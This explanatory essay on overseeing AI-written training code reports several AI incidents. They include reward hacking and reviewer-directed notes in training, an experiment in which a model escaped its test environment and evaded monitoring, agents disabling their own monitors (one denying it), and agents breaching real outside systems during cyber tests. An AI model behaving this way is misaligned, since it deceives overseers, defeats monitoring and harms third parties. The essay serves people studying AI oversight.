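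Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the fullest account of faults in training. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing "environments", the scored tasks that models practise on, faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Engineers traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or agents wrote that code, so the episode shows that faults in training code can reach models, but not that agents cause them.

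In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed flags from automated monitors as false alarms. Adding human review at the end of the process made it worse in those cases, though Anthropic doesn't say how often reviewers were right to dismiss a flag.

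Models learn from such flaws. In February, Claude Mythos Preview began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks without one. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. A company can therefore undo bad training much as it reverts code, if someone notices in time.

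To see what would happen if flaws in training environments went unnoticed, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own rewards and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than a normal training run would, so it shows that such flaws can cause this behavior, but not that they usually do.

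A bad tendency would be harder to remove than an ordinary bug if it also made models worse at spotting it. If reviewers have a 50% chance of catching a fault in each generation of models, the fault has about a 6% chance of surviving four generations. If it makes the reviewing models overlook it, so that they catch it only 10% of the time, that chance rises to 66%. Outside deliberate experiments, nobody has publicly shown a model passing a tendency to its successor through code it wrote or approved, though the spread of cheating between agents in Vaid's experiments makes this easier to imagine.

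### How much faster models are improving

If models improve twice as fast, people have about half as long to examine each step before the next one. The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

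The estimate relies on an index that combines many test scores into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. If the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

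Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, concluded from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful because agents tend to repeat code a program already contains.

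In a standard economic formula where coding is a third of the work and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If half the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises to only about 1.6 times its original level.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing the material could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

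Anthropic's own reports have been harder to rely on. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because a survey it cited provided little evidence. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. "Less than two" is accurate for 1.97, but "about two" would have been more informative.

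The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected progress rather than observations of current models, though either is enough under the policy.

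By contrast, Google's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many changes a person reviewed. Someone who tells an agent to try a different approach has steered the change but may never read it, and the other 12% may still have had a human reviewer.

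Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). His claim doesn't necessarily contradict the report. As Narayanan pointed out, people use the phrase for very different achievements, and AI could contribute a lot to each new model without making the overall trend steeper. The report is probably better evidence than an interview remark because it contains measurements, though both came from Google.

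### Agents that overstepped their limits

An agent that reviews or writes training code has to respect the limits its company sets. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. On October 3, an agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then denied doing so to the programmer. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

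Both cases may have innocent explanations. Someone had told the first agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have taken that instruction too literally. The second may have dropped the monitor by accident, as a programmer might when copying code, and its denial could have been a mistake. OpenAI said it had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider these its most severe incidents.

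The remedy depends on why this happened. An automated check that monitoring is on would prevent a repeat if the second agent made a copying error, but if agents are inclined to avoid monitoring, they may find a way around the check. In either case, the monitor was off and the programmer who asked about it got a false answer.

The most serious incidents came from tests in which companies asked models to carry out cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI agents in such a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. OpenAI also reported, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed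 evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This incident comes closest to the danger in training code, because people use evaluations to find out what a model has learned.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident. In a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

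The instructions in Anthropic's tests said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Anthropic therefore thought at first that Claude had made a mostly innocent mistake, taking real systems for part of the exercise.

After a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew that account. It concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done and no sign of goals beyond the task. One model stopped by itself after it identified the systems as real, but it carried on in most of the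 reruns.

How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs in the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test was about one in five. Neither rate applies to ordinary programming, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and more safeguards are running. But a company that merges 17,000 changes a day, as Anthropic did in early September, would have about five serious incidents a week even at the lower rate.

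Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. An author's explanation of its own code could mislead a reviewing agent in the same way. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

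The incidents during attack exercises are weak evidence about how agents treat limits in everyday work. OpenAI's October cases are milder but more relevant, because they happened during internal coding.

### Who answers for code that nobody read

Better models might fix much of this, but they would not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if a subtle error in StrongDM's security software let an attacker in and no person had seen the code. Liability could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product.

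According to the essay, software contracts also haven't changed. The clauses that limited a seller's liability when dozens of engineers had read every line of code still apply when nobody has read any of it. A confident seller could instead offer a warranty based on test scores. But insurers have no category for such software, and investors would see the warranty as taking on liability for no reason, so companies keep the old wording.

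The essay makes the gap in the law sound wider than it probably is. A customer harmed by a faulty product can often hold the seller responsible without showing who inspected it. It is harder to say whether a court would consider it careless to ship code that only agents had checked. The court would compare the company's conduct with normal practice in the industry, which is changing.

Some existing rules call for human oversight or an independent reviewer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to trust the output too much, and stop the system. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit but not writing software as such. The security standard for businesses that handle card payments requires anyone who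 reviews code by hand to know how to review code and not to be its author, but it also allows automated review.

Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that followed this code would have left its monitor on. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and writing a rule down doesn't mean a model will follow it. The code also protects people's ability to stop an agent but doesn't help them know when to do so.

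### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders inspect their work from the inside. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements for embedded assessments with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

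These evaluators can't review the code itself. If METR's two and a half people at Anthropic had tried to read every change in early September, each would have had to read about 6,800 a day. Evaluators can instead learn how the review process works, compare the company's public statements with its private data, and interview staff. METR's finding about the August report shows that this is useful, since nobody outside the company could otherwise have known that the private version was less certain.

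A bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR's power is mostly the ability to publicize its findings, and the company it evaluates can redact some of them. An evaluator may therefore know that a process is unsafe but lack the authority to stop it, and an executive with that authority may be unaware of the problem.

### Whether a manager who can't read the code is overseeing it

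There is a good case that an executive who is accountable for all the code that trains a company's models can oversee it without understanding any of it. A hospital director doesn't need to know how to perform surgery, only to notice that too many patients are dying and to have the power to close the ward. Anthropic froze its training environments for a month and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A manager could make either decision without reading any code. Unlike an agent, someone who will lose their job over a disaster also has a reason to ask difficult questions.

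But the director can count deaths, whereas a fault in training code may cause no visible harm until the company has released the model. Until then, the executive depends on what others report. The programmer in OpenAI's second case asked the right question and got a false answer. The people at Anthropic who dismissed valid flags had the authority to act on them but used it to keep flawed environments in training. If the executive can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, giving them authority does little except provide the company with someone to blame.

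I would put the dividing line at whether the executive has sources of information that don't depend on the agents under review.

A manager could have engineers secretly plant faults in a copy of the training code and count how many the reviewing agents catch. Anyone can understand the result, and the agents can't change it with a persuasive explanation. The engineers still need to know the training code well enough to plant realistic faults, but the manager doesn't.
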